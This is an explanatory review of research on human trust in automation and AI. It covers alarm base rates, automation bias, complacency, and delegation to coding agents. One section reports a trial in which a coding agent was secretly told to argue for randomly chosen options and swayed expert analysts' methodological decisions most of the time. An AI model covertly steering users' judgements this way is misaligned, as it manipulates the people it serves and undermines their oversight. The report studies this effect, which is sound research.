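Even a good alarm will give mostly false warnings if danger is rare. Suppose an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, and one case in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 cases, it sounds in 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 warnings are true, or about 16%. Its silence is much more trustworthy, since only five of the 9,410 silent cases are dangerous.

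An operator's trust in such an alarm depends on what they count as a success. Under Guo and Yang's model, with weights of 1 and 3, an operator who counts all 10,000 cases would have a trust of about 0.86, because the system is right 95% of the time. An operator who counts only cases where the alarm sounds would have a trust of about 0.06. The second operator is more typical, because a false alarm interrupts their work, but nobody notices when an alarm correctly stays silent.

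Designers can make an alarm more believable by making it less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangers. Suppose the less sensitive alarm sounds in 80% of 100 dangerous cases and 1% of 9,900 safe ones. It would produce 80 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 45% of its alarms would be true. But it would miss 20 dangers, while the more sensitive alarm would miss five. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed danger causes and how often operators would have ignored the more sensitive alarm. If they ignored one in five of its alarms, true or false, they would respond to only 76 of the 100 dangers. With the less sensitive alarm, they would respond to 80 if they acted on it every time.

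### Does distrust spread?

Participants in the simulated pasteurisation plants judged each automatic controller on its own behaviour, so their distrust was mostly limited to the component that had failed. Lee and See report that, in both Lee and Moray's experiment and Muir and Moray's, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Muir and Moray found that distrust spread within a single component. When a pump's display was faulty, participants also lost trust in the pump's control system, which worked properly. The Eurocontrol review warns that this kind of spread could lead operators to monitor equipment unnecessarily and override good decisions.

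Keller and Rice (2010) had participants perform a simulated flight task while monitoring gauges with the help of separate automated aids. Participants treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one, which suggests that they trusted or distrusted the aids as a single system.

The difference may come from how easily participants could keep track of each component. A pump and a heater do different jobs, and their faults have different effects on the juice. Two aids that monitor similar gauges are easier to confuse, particularly for someone who is also flying. If this explanation is right, distrust should spread more widely when components look alike and the operator is busy.

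An operator who loses trust in one component should also trust the others less if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose a hospital has three drones, and one misses its landing pad. If a worn motor caused the miss, the failure is weak evidence that the other two drones are unreliable, unless their motors are equally old. If a software update caused it and all three drones received the update, the operator should ground them all. An operator who knows only that one drone failed cannot tell whether to ground the others.

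### Repairing trust

Good performance after a fault can restore trust. In experiments by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, fault-free operation restored trust, according to the Eurocontrol review. Jieun Lee also found that trust could recover once a machine was working without errors. But operators have to see that the system is working. Lee and See point out that operators can watch how well an aid highlights possible targets before they rely on it, but they have to switch on an automatic pump controller to see it work.

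Trust recovers most slowly in the operators who lost the most, because they use the system least. Suppose a technician needs to see 12 successful landings to trust the drone as much as before. A technician who still sends every sample by air will see them in 12 deliveries, but one who sends only every fourth sample by air will need 48. One who now sends every sample by car will never see them. Lee and See suggest that this feedback can turn a small difference in initial trust into a large difference in use, with one operator relying on automation almost completely and another working almost entirely by hand.

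Robot designers have also tried to repair trust with words. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which robots apologised, denied the failure, explained it or promised to do better. After three failures, none of these fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. In later work by the same researchers, apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion, and explanations worked better when people thought it acted intentionally.

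It may be a good thing that the apologies did not fully restore trust. Three failures are evidence that a robot is unreliable, and an apology does not make a fourth any less likely. If apologies had fully restored trust, they might only have made people trust a bad robot too much. A promise to do better is informative only if someone has changed the robot.

A correct explanation is more useful because it can help the operator predict when the system is likely to fail again, as with the drone whose camera faced the sun. The Eurocontrol review describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which students who learned the conditions under which an automated aid was likely to make errors performed better with it. An explanation that only sounds plausible could restore trust just as well without improving decisions, so researchers need to measure both performance and trust.

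### Do people abandon algorithms that make mistakes?

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. In their experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely than others to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Choosing the human was therefore a mistake and an example of disuse.

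Other research gives this claim some support. Lee and See cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred automated aids. *The dynamics of trust*, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, reports in its abstract that the relationship between trust and delegating tasks took the same form for human and automated partners, but was weaker for human partners. An equal loss of trust might therefore lead an operator to take back more work from a machine than from a colleague.

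But people do not always give up on a machine after seeing it fail. In several of the plant simulations, participants kept working with the same system after faults, and their trust recovered. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster after watching past forecasts, so those who rejected the algorithm had no chance to regain trust in it. Recent findings also contradict the common explanation that people reject machines after errors because they expect machines to be perfect.

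Professional operators sometimes accept frequent errors for years. European air traffic controllers came to rely on Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns them when two aircraft may come too close together, even though it was known to produce "nuisance" alerts. These alerts are technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem. The Eurocontrol review concludes that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits.

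## When do operators hand over control?

Operators tend to hand a task to a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do it. Lee and Moray proposed this hypothesis in 1994, and later experiments broadly support it. But habit, workload and general attitudes to automation also affect the choice, and people who work with AI systems sometimes hand over decisions without meaning to.

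### Trust and self-confidence

Self-confidence here means an operator's belief that they can do the task well without the system. According to Lee and Moray, operators will use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and will work by hand when the reverse is true.

Suppose two of the hospital's technicians, Maya and Tom, can either let the drone land itself or land it by remote control. Both rate their trust in the automatic landing at 70 out of 100. Maya has flown model aircraft for years and rates her own landings at 85, so she lands the drone by hand. Tom learned last month and rates his at 50, so he lets the drone land itself.

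One gusty evening, both operators' trust in the automatic landing falls to 60. Maya has never been good in gusts, and her self-confidence falls to 55. She now switches to the automatic landing, although she trusts it less than she did that morning. A manager who judged her trust by how much she used the system would wrongly conclude that her trust had risen.

Lee and Moray tested the hypothesis on the simulated pasteurisation plant from their earlier study of faults. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and chose how much to use each of the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence varied separately, and together they corresponded to how much operators used the controllers. John Lee reports in his thesis that a model based on both, with an allowance for each operator's bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in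 use of the three controllers.

In the model, an operator's use of automation also depends partly on their use in the previous run. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the percentage of a run that an operator spends in automatic mode is 0.6 times the previous run's percentage, plus 0.4 times trust minus self-confidence, plus a personal bias of 20. An operator whose trust is 20 points below their self-confidence settles at 30% automatic. If their trust then jumps to 20 points above, their use rises to 46% in the next run and 56% in the one after, then gradually approaches 70%, a lag called inertia. A higher bias instead raises the level at which use settles, so an operator with a bias of 28 uses the automation 70% of the time even when trust and self-confidence are equal, compared with 50% for an operator with a bias of 20.

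The figures of 61% to 86% are far higher than the roughly 2% of variation in reliance that trust explained in the studies Patton collected. Part of the increase probably comes from adding self-confidence and part from following the same people over time, but part comes from inertia and bias. If use in one run correlates at 0.8 with use in the run before, the previous run alone accounts for 64% of the variance, without any information about trust. The range therefore describes how well the whole model fits, and the difference between trust and self-confidence accounts for only part of that fit.

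The difference between trust and self-confidence ratings can also be hard to interpret, because a rating of 70 on each need not stand for the same chance of success. Some people may be modest on questionnaires, and their modesty would appear in the model as a bias towards automation. Lee's third experiment suggests that the bias reflects more than modesty. In that experiment, which repeated the test with different faults, the model still described operators' choices, and their biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

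### Workload and difficulty

Harder work could lead operators to use automation more, either by lowering their self-confidence or by giving them too much to do. Patton ran three experiments to test this. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse, doing two tasks at once, in an easier and a harder version. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Automation use did not differ between the two versions, which is what Lee and Moray's hypothesis predicts, because self-confidence did not differ either.

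In Patton's second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. This time, use of the automation differed between the easiest level and the hardest. They rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether difficulty affected use by changing their self-confidence. In the third experiment, participants did the same task and reported how demanding it felt. Both perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence affected use. How hard the operator finds a task may matter more than how hard the designer thinks it is.

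Workload had much less influence in the driving study reported in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025). Sixteen people drove a simulated car through a city with construction zones, and could switch its automation on or off as they liked. The automation never failed, but nobody told them that. At some intersections the simulation paused so they could rate their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident.

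Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that drivers have their own thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and use the automation if trust is high enough, risk is low enough or workload is high enough. The trust threshold, the risk threshold or both mattered for most drivers, but the workload threshold mattered for only one. The researchers suggest that watching the automation was not demanding enough for workload to matter, since the drivers had no second task. By contrast, the military aviators who accepted more prompts to automate when they felt busy had four tasks.

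A rule with a fixed threshold for trust leaves out self-confidence. If a driver's self-confidence never changes, the threshold can stand in for it. But suppose a driver ignores a navigation system in their home city, where they know the back streets, and follows it in a city they have never visited. Lee and Moray's hypothesis explains the change by a fall in self-confidence. A fixed threshold can explain it only if the driver also trusts the system more away from home.

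Because any one of the three conditions is enough, the rule also has the odd consequence that a driver with high trust will leave the automation on however dangerous the road seems. Real drivers presumably weigh trust against risk. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. Jeevanandam and Jain had to fit a separate model to each driver, and the models fitted several drivers well, but not all.

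### Handing over to a person

In the plant simulations reported in *The dynamics of trust*, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, trust affected delegation less when participants believed their partner was human. Delegation then also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they seemed to that partner. The paper concludes that people would work together better if they judged more accurately how others see them.

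Operators sharing control with a colleague may also consider what the colleague thinks, a concern that doesn't arise with a machine. A technician may worry that taking a landing back from a colleague will look like an insult, or may hand one over because they suspect the colleague thinks they are careless.

### Why an unused system stays unused

Lee and See describe a feedback loop through which distrust can sustain itself, because an operator who stops using a system also stops seeing how well it works. In a hypothetical example, a drone lands itself successfully in gusts 80% of the time, while technicians landing it by hand succeed 75% of the time. Each technician tries the automatic landing five times and keeps using it only if at least four attempts succeed. About 26% of technicians will see three or fewer successes and go back to landing by hand, so they won't find out that the automatic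 landing is more reliable.

Now suppose the drone succeeds only 70% of the time, so the technicians are better. About 53% of them will see at least four successes and keep using it. After watching enough further landings, most of these technicians should notice that it fails more often than they do. Too much trust is therefore easier to correct than too little, provided that operators notice the failures.

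An operator's self-confidence can strengthen the loop. The technicians who land by hand get more practice and have good reason to become more confident in their skills, while the others' skills fade, as Bainbridge predicted. After a year, two technicians who started with almost the same opinions could each be right to prefer the landing method they use.

In his fourth experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A sceptical operator who keeps a system running therefore collects more evidence about it than a trusting one, and can change their mind. Distrust becomes self-sustaining only when the operator switches the system off and can no longer see how it performs.

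### One AI system for several tasks

General-purpose AI systems complicate the choice, because the same system may be good at one task and bad at the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order, and either answered each item themselves or let the AI answer it.

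After every item, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not used it. They could therefore see how well the AI performed without using it, which they could not have done with a pump controller. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

Participants were more likely to delegate to the AI the more accurate they believed it to be, and less likely the more confident they were in themselves. The researchers estimate that for a participant who is equally likely to delegate or not, raising their belief in the AI by 20 points would increase their chance of delegating to about 60%. Raising their self-confidence by 20 points would reduce it to about 42%, and raising both would leave it at about 52%.

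Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI drive delegation more than self-confidence does, but their evidence for this ranking is weak. The coefficients were 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, a difference in size of 0.38, which is about as large as the standard error of each. Lee and Moray's simpler hypothesis, that both count equally, fits the data almost as well. Biswas and colleagues also write in their introduction that self-confidence did not predict delegation once they controlled for belief, but their own results contradict this.

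Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of another. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85% of the time would rate it about 12 points higher at the start of the grammar task than someone who finished the travel task at 45%, though the AI was wrong on 70% of the grammar items for both.

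The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A participant who knows only that one AI does all three tasks can reasonably take a good performance on one as evidence about the others. Real systems are often consistently better or worse across tasks, and nobody told the participants that this one had been scripted otherwise. The carry-over was a mistake in this experiment and might be sensible outside it, but a user who relies on it for a task the system does badly will still delegate too much.

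Within each task, participants changed their minds slowly. Before starting, they said how far one right or wrong answer would move their estimate, and the researchers used this to calculate how far each later answer should have moved it. The actual changes were about half as large. Perhaps people react too little to evidence about AI, or they overestimated beforehand how much one answer would sway them. Either way, they had little chance to learn from ten items that the AI was poor at grammar.

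People's general attitudes mattered here too, as they had in Lee's plant. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be 8.4 points higher, on average.

### How users delegate to a coding agent

Records from real work show people giving an AI agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

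More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

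The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, though that reading is plausible. A newcomer who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it instead of interrupting. If most interruptions happen in automatically approved sessions, doubling the number of those sessions would roughly double interruptions, even if people watched each session as closely as before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which need more input.

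The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had presumably left long before reaching that point. Some of the apparent growth in trust may therefore come from sceptics leaving. This is the same feedback loop as before, because people who stopped using the agent produced no further data about it, for themselves or for Anthropic.

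Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, or because it needed less correction.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real users' conversations with coding agents, suggests that interruptions are only a small part of what users do to keep control. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, but they pushed back against the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Most of their correcting came after the agent had stopped, so they handed over the work but kept the right to reject it.

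The two studies differ on how often the agent hands back control. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The mix of users and tasks may explain the difference, but operators should not assume that an agent will ask when it is unsure.

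Software work is also easy to delegate, because users can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers on how they use Claude. According to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, they said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, mainly tasks that were boring or easy to check. Lee and Moray's hypothesis doesn't include boredom or ease of checking. A programmer may hand over a dull task that they could do better themselves. They may also hand over an easily checked task without much trust, because a failure will do little harm.

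*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on four of its plans, and notes that users had already been approving 97% of requests. New users who keep the default will no longer approve each action themselves, so the share of automatically approved sessions on those plans will probably rise whether or not users trust the agent more.

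### Handing over without deciding to

A randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) suggests that operators may not know when they are handing something over, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They had to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

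The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each decision, the researchers had picked two reasonable options and told the agent to favour one, chosen at random. The agent was to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to drop it if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Analysts could reach 86% if, for example, they followed the agent on 72% of decisions and ignored it on the other 28%, where they would match its choice by chance half the time.

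Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Yet 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They were partly right, because the agent had a much smaller effect on the recommendation than on the decisions about method. When it favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts backed that option, against 36% when it favoured a different approach.

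The trial doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into a clear mistake, because both options were reasonable and an analyst who deferred to the agent lost little. But these analysts had, at least formally, kept the decisions about method for themselves, and a random instruction still determined most of those decisions. Comparing trust with self-confidence can't explain a choice that the operator doesn't see as one between the machine and themselves.

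Eleven other analysts declined to use an agent. Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average than the fifty who accepted. If experience makes analysts more self-confident, Lee and Moray's hypothesis would predict that those who declined had more experience. But experienced analysts may also have had more practice with agents, and so more reason to trust them.

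## Why do operators stop checking a system they trust?

Operators stop checking a system mostly because it usually works and other tasks need their attention. Trust makes this more likely but isn't the only cause, since people also neglect to check automation they know is mediocre. Researchers describe the problem with two overlapping terms, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring a system too little. Automation bias is using the system's cues in place of other evidence, either by following a cue that the evidence contradicts or by failing to act because the system gave no cue.

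Automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. Suppose the hospital's drone has a program that warns the technician when the battery is low. A technician who overlooks a falling voltage because no warning appeared makes an omission error. A technician who orders an emergency landing because of a false warning, even though the screen shows a normal voltage, makes a commission error. The Royal Majesty's officers made an omission error when they relied on a position alarm that stayed silent.

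Complacency is harder to identify, because judging that an operator monitored "too little" requires knowing how much monitoring was right. In its reporting system for aviation incidents, NASA described complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator who already knows that the system failed will easily conclude that the assumption was unjustified.

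### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

The standard experiments on complacency are the two in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which forty people took part. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

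Participants did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored four gauges for malfunctions. They did the first two tasks by hand, while automation handled most of the gauge malfunctions. When it detected one, a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

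Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation detected the same number in every block, either 14 or nine. For the other participants, it alternated between 14 and nine. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

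In the first block, detection of automation failures did not differ significantly between participants whose automation varied in reliability and those whose automation stayed constant. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught more failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives averages of 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. The review also reports a similar effect in experienced pilots, so inexperience does not explain it.

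The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes without telling anyone. Participants who were used to constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other participants did.

Participants could see the failures when they looked. In the 1993 article, people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Detection was poor only when other tasks competed for their attention.

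Trust in the automation's reliability does not easily explain one result. In the constant condition, people whose automation missed seven in 16 malfunctions were no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two in 16. The less reliable automation missed a fault about every 86 seconds, which should not inspire much trust. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest instead that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and have little reason to revise it if the device keeps behaving the same way. However, the subgroups were small, and the researchers report detection rates but no ratings of trust, so this explanation remains a guess.

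### Following the machine's cue

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka measured both kinds of automation bias. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

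| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six, though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

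Yet the aid improved performance overall. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid responded correctly to about six fewer than students without it, but on the other 88 they responded correctly to about 11 more (the fourth row of the table minus the third). If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

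Students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%. They also underestimated how often its directives were right. Teaching them how reliable the aid was might therefore have made them check it even less. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and the feeling's correlation with commission errors was 0.66.

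Skitka's report is inconsistent about how perceived reliability relates to errors. The table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, as one would expect if doubt leads people to check. The text states the opposite. The table is more likely to be right, because someone seems to have misread the negative signs when writing the text.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to the number of errors in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (commission errors). Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Telling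 students that they must verify every directive also made no significant difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Professional pilots make these errors as well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked pilots who were used to computerised cockpits to fly scenarios in which the automation missed problems or gave false cues. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This could mean that feeling responsible makes pilots check, or that careful pilots both feel responsible and check.

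When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot asked whether other instruments confirmed a warning may therefore give a sincere but false answer. These false memories also make it hard to tell from interviews whether a pilot who made a commission error did not look at the other instruments, looked and decided to believe the automation, or looked without taking in what they showed.

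### When is it reasonable to look less?

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray argued in 2003 that operators with several things to watch must divide their attention, so even one who divides it perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. He thought researchers should call operators complacent only if they check a system less often than would be optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes an earlier objection by Moray and Inagaki (2000) that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals.

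Parasuraman's results show how much detection depends on how often participants look at the gauges. A malfunction that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. If one glance is enough to spot it, a participant who looks every 12 seconds will catch about 83% of such malfunctions, and one who looks every 30 seconds will catch about 33%. These figures are very close to the averages for the two conditions, so participants in the constant condition may have looked regularly, but less often than those in the other condition.

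Whether checking every 30 seconds is enough depends on how common failures are, how much harm a missed one does, and how much attention a glance takes from other work. Suppose a gauge shows a fault once in 100 hours, for ten seconds, and catching it saves $500. To be sure of catching it, an operator must look every ten seconds, or 36,000 times in 100 hours, so each glance is worth about 1.4 cents. If the attention it takes from other work is worth more than that, the operator does better to ignore the gauge entirely. If the fault appears once an hour instead, each glance is worth about $1.39, and ignoring the gauge is probably a mistake.

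This calculation assumes that the operator knows the failure rate. Real operators have to estimate it from experience, and one who never checks the system can't find out that the rate has risen. Even a very reliable system is therefore worth checking occasionally, both to catch faults and to learn whether its failure rate has changed.

The cockpit experiments contain some evidence against the idea that participants were simply saving attention for better uses. If people in the constant condition looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, they should have done those tasks better, but they missed failures without doing significantly better on them. Skitka's students with the aid also missed failures, and they didn't track their target significantly better than the other students. If people were adjusting their checks to the failure rate, those whose automation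 missed seven malfunctions per block should have checked more than those whose automation missed two, and so caught a larger share.

Other features of the experiments support Moray's view. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on the manual tasks. Participants whose automation kept changing in reliability also had good reason to check it more, because its recent performance was a poor guide to how it would perform over the next ten minutes. Neither report describes a penalty for missing a failure, so nobody can calculate how often participants should have checked.

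To separate complacency from reasonable sampling, an experiment would have to measure how often participants look and let researchers calculate how often they should. An eye tracker could record every glance at the gauges. The researchers could pay participants for each task, charge them for each missed failure, and tell them the failure rate. They could then raise the failure rate for some participants and the charge for others. Reasonable participants would look more often in both cases and earn close to the maximum. Complacent ones would look too rarely and lose money. Participants who looked often enough but still missed failures would be looking without noticing, which is a different problem.

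### Complacent attitudes and complacent behaviour

Operators' attitudes towards automation may not show who will become complacent. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire that uses these attitudes to measure people's potential for complacency. Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested 24 people without pilot training on the same three cockpit tasks. High scorers on the questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, although a high score was meant to indicate more potential for complacency.

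The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, but the result is a good reason not to use such a score to decide who should monitor a system. People who like automation may be more comfortable with computers in general, and so have more attention to spare for the gauges. Someone can also think highly of automation and still check it, which fits the low correlations Patton found between trust and reliance.

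### Knowledge of AI and automation bias

People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it. This is the main finding of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before AI assistants were in wide use. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

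Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

However, the survey's index measured exposure to AI more than knowledge of it. Two fifths of the score came from experience, such as using AI applications or writing code, and two fifths from familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends. Only one fifth came from two factual questions, and 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both correctly. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who understand how AI systems work.

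In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

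Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice estimates the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's on both measures.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education and training may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In five untimed practice trials they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice. The difference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five trials are a crude measure of skill. In the same regression, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted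 who followed wrong advice, which counts against the view that learning about AI protected the cadets.

The cadets switched answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5% of trials) as for one described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Following the well-tested adviser more often was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so that adviser was no more accurate than the other.

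The experiment also appears to show that cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets had AI advice in 516 of the easier trials, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice would have contradicted those answers only about 60 times. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice, so they must have included many trials in which a cadet gave the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet left it unchanged.

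Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also not practising officers, and their AI adviser was a scripted message. The fifty analysts who let Claude Code steer their choice of method were professionals working with a real AI agent, but both options in that trial were reasonable, so commission errors could not be measured.

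### Ten minutes of manual control

Briefly handing a task back to operators can improve their monitoring after the automation resumes. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of simulated cockpit, over three 30-minute sessions. All groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. One group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did this. Both groups detected significantly more of the automation's failures after it resumed than they had before.

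The manual period may have helped by giving participants practice at spotting faults, by breaking the routine of leaving the gauges to the automation, or by reminding them that the gauges were their responsibility too. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. If the benefit came from practice, a training session before the shift might work as well, but if it came from breaking the routine, the operator would need to take over during the shift, probably more than once.

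Switching between manual and automatic control might itself disrupt performance. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1992 with 18 people, who each had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time and then took it back. They did not perform significantly worse after taking the task back than before. However, six people for each automated task could have been too few to detect a moderate decline, and participants were never away from manual control for long. A pilot who has not landed by hand for months may find it much harder to resume manual control, which is the danger Bainbridge described.

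## What helps operators judge a system correctly?

Ten minutes of manual control can make operators look at a system again, but looking doesn't necessarily tell them how far to depend on it. Designers and trainers can help by stating how often the system is right overall, explaining why it makes mistakes, showing its reasoning, attaching a confidence level to each answer, or letting operators practise with its failures. Most of these aids can change how much people trust or follow a system, but helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones is harder.

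### Stating the overall reliability

The simplest aid is to state the system's accuracy, such as "right 75% of the time". This directly targets perceived reliability, because operators would otherwise have to estimate the system's reliability from experience. People don't simply adopt the figure, though. Ventura and colleagues told everyone in the skin-lesion study the AI's overall accuracy, but participants' own estimates did not just repeat it.

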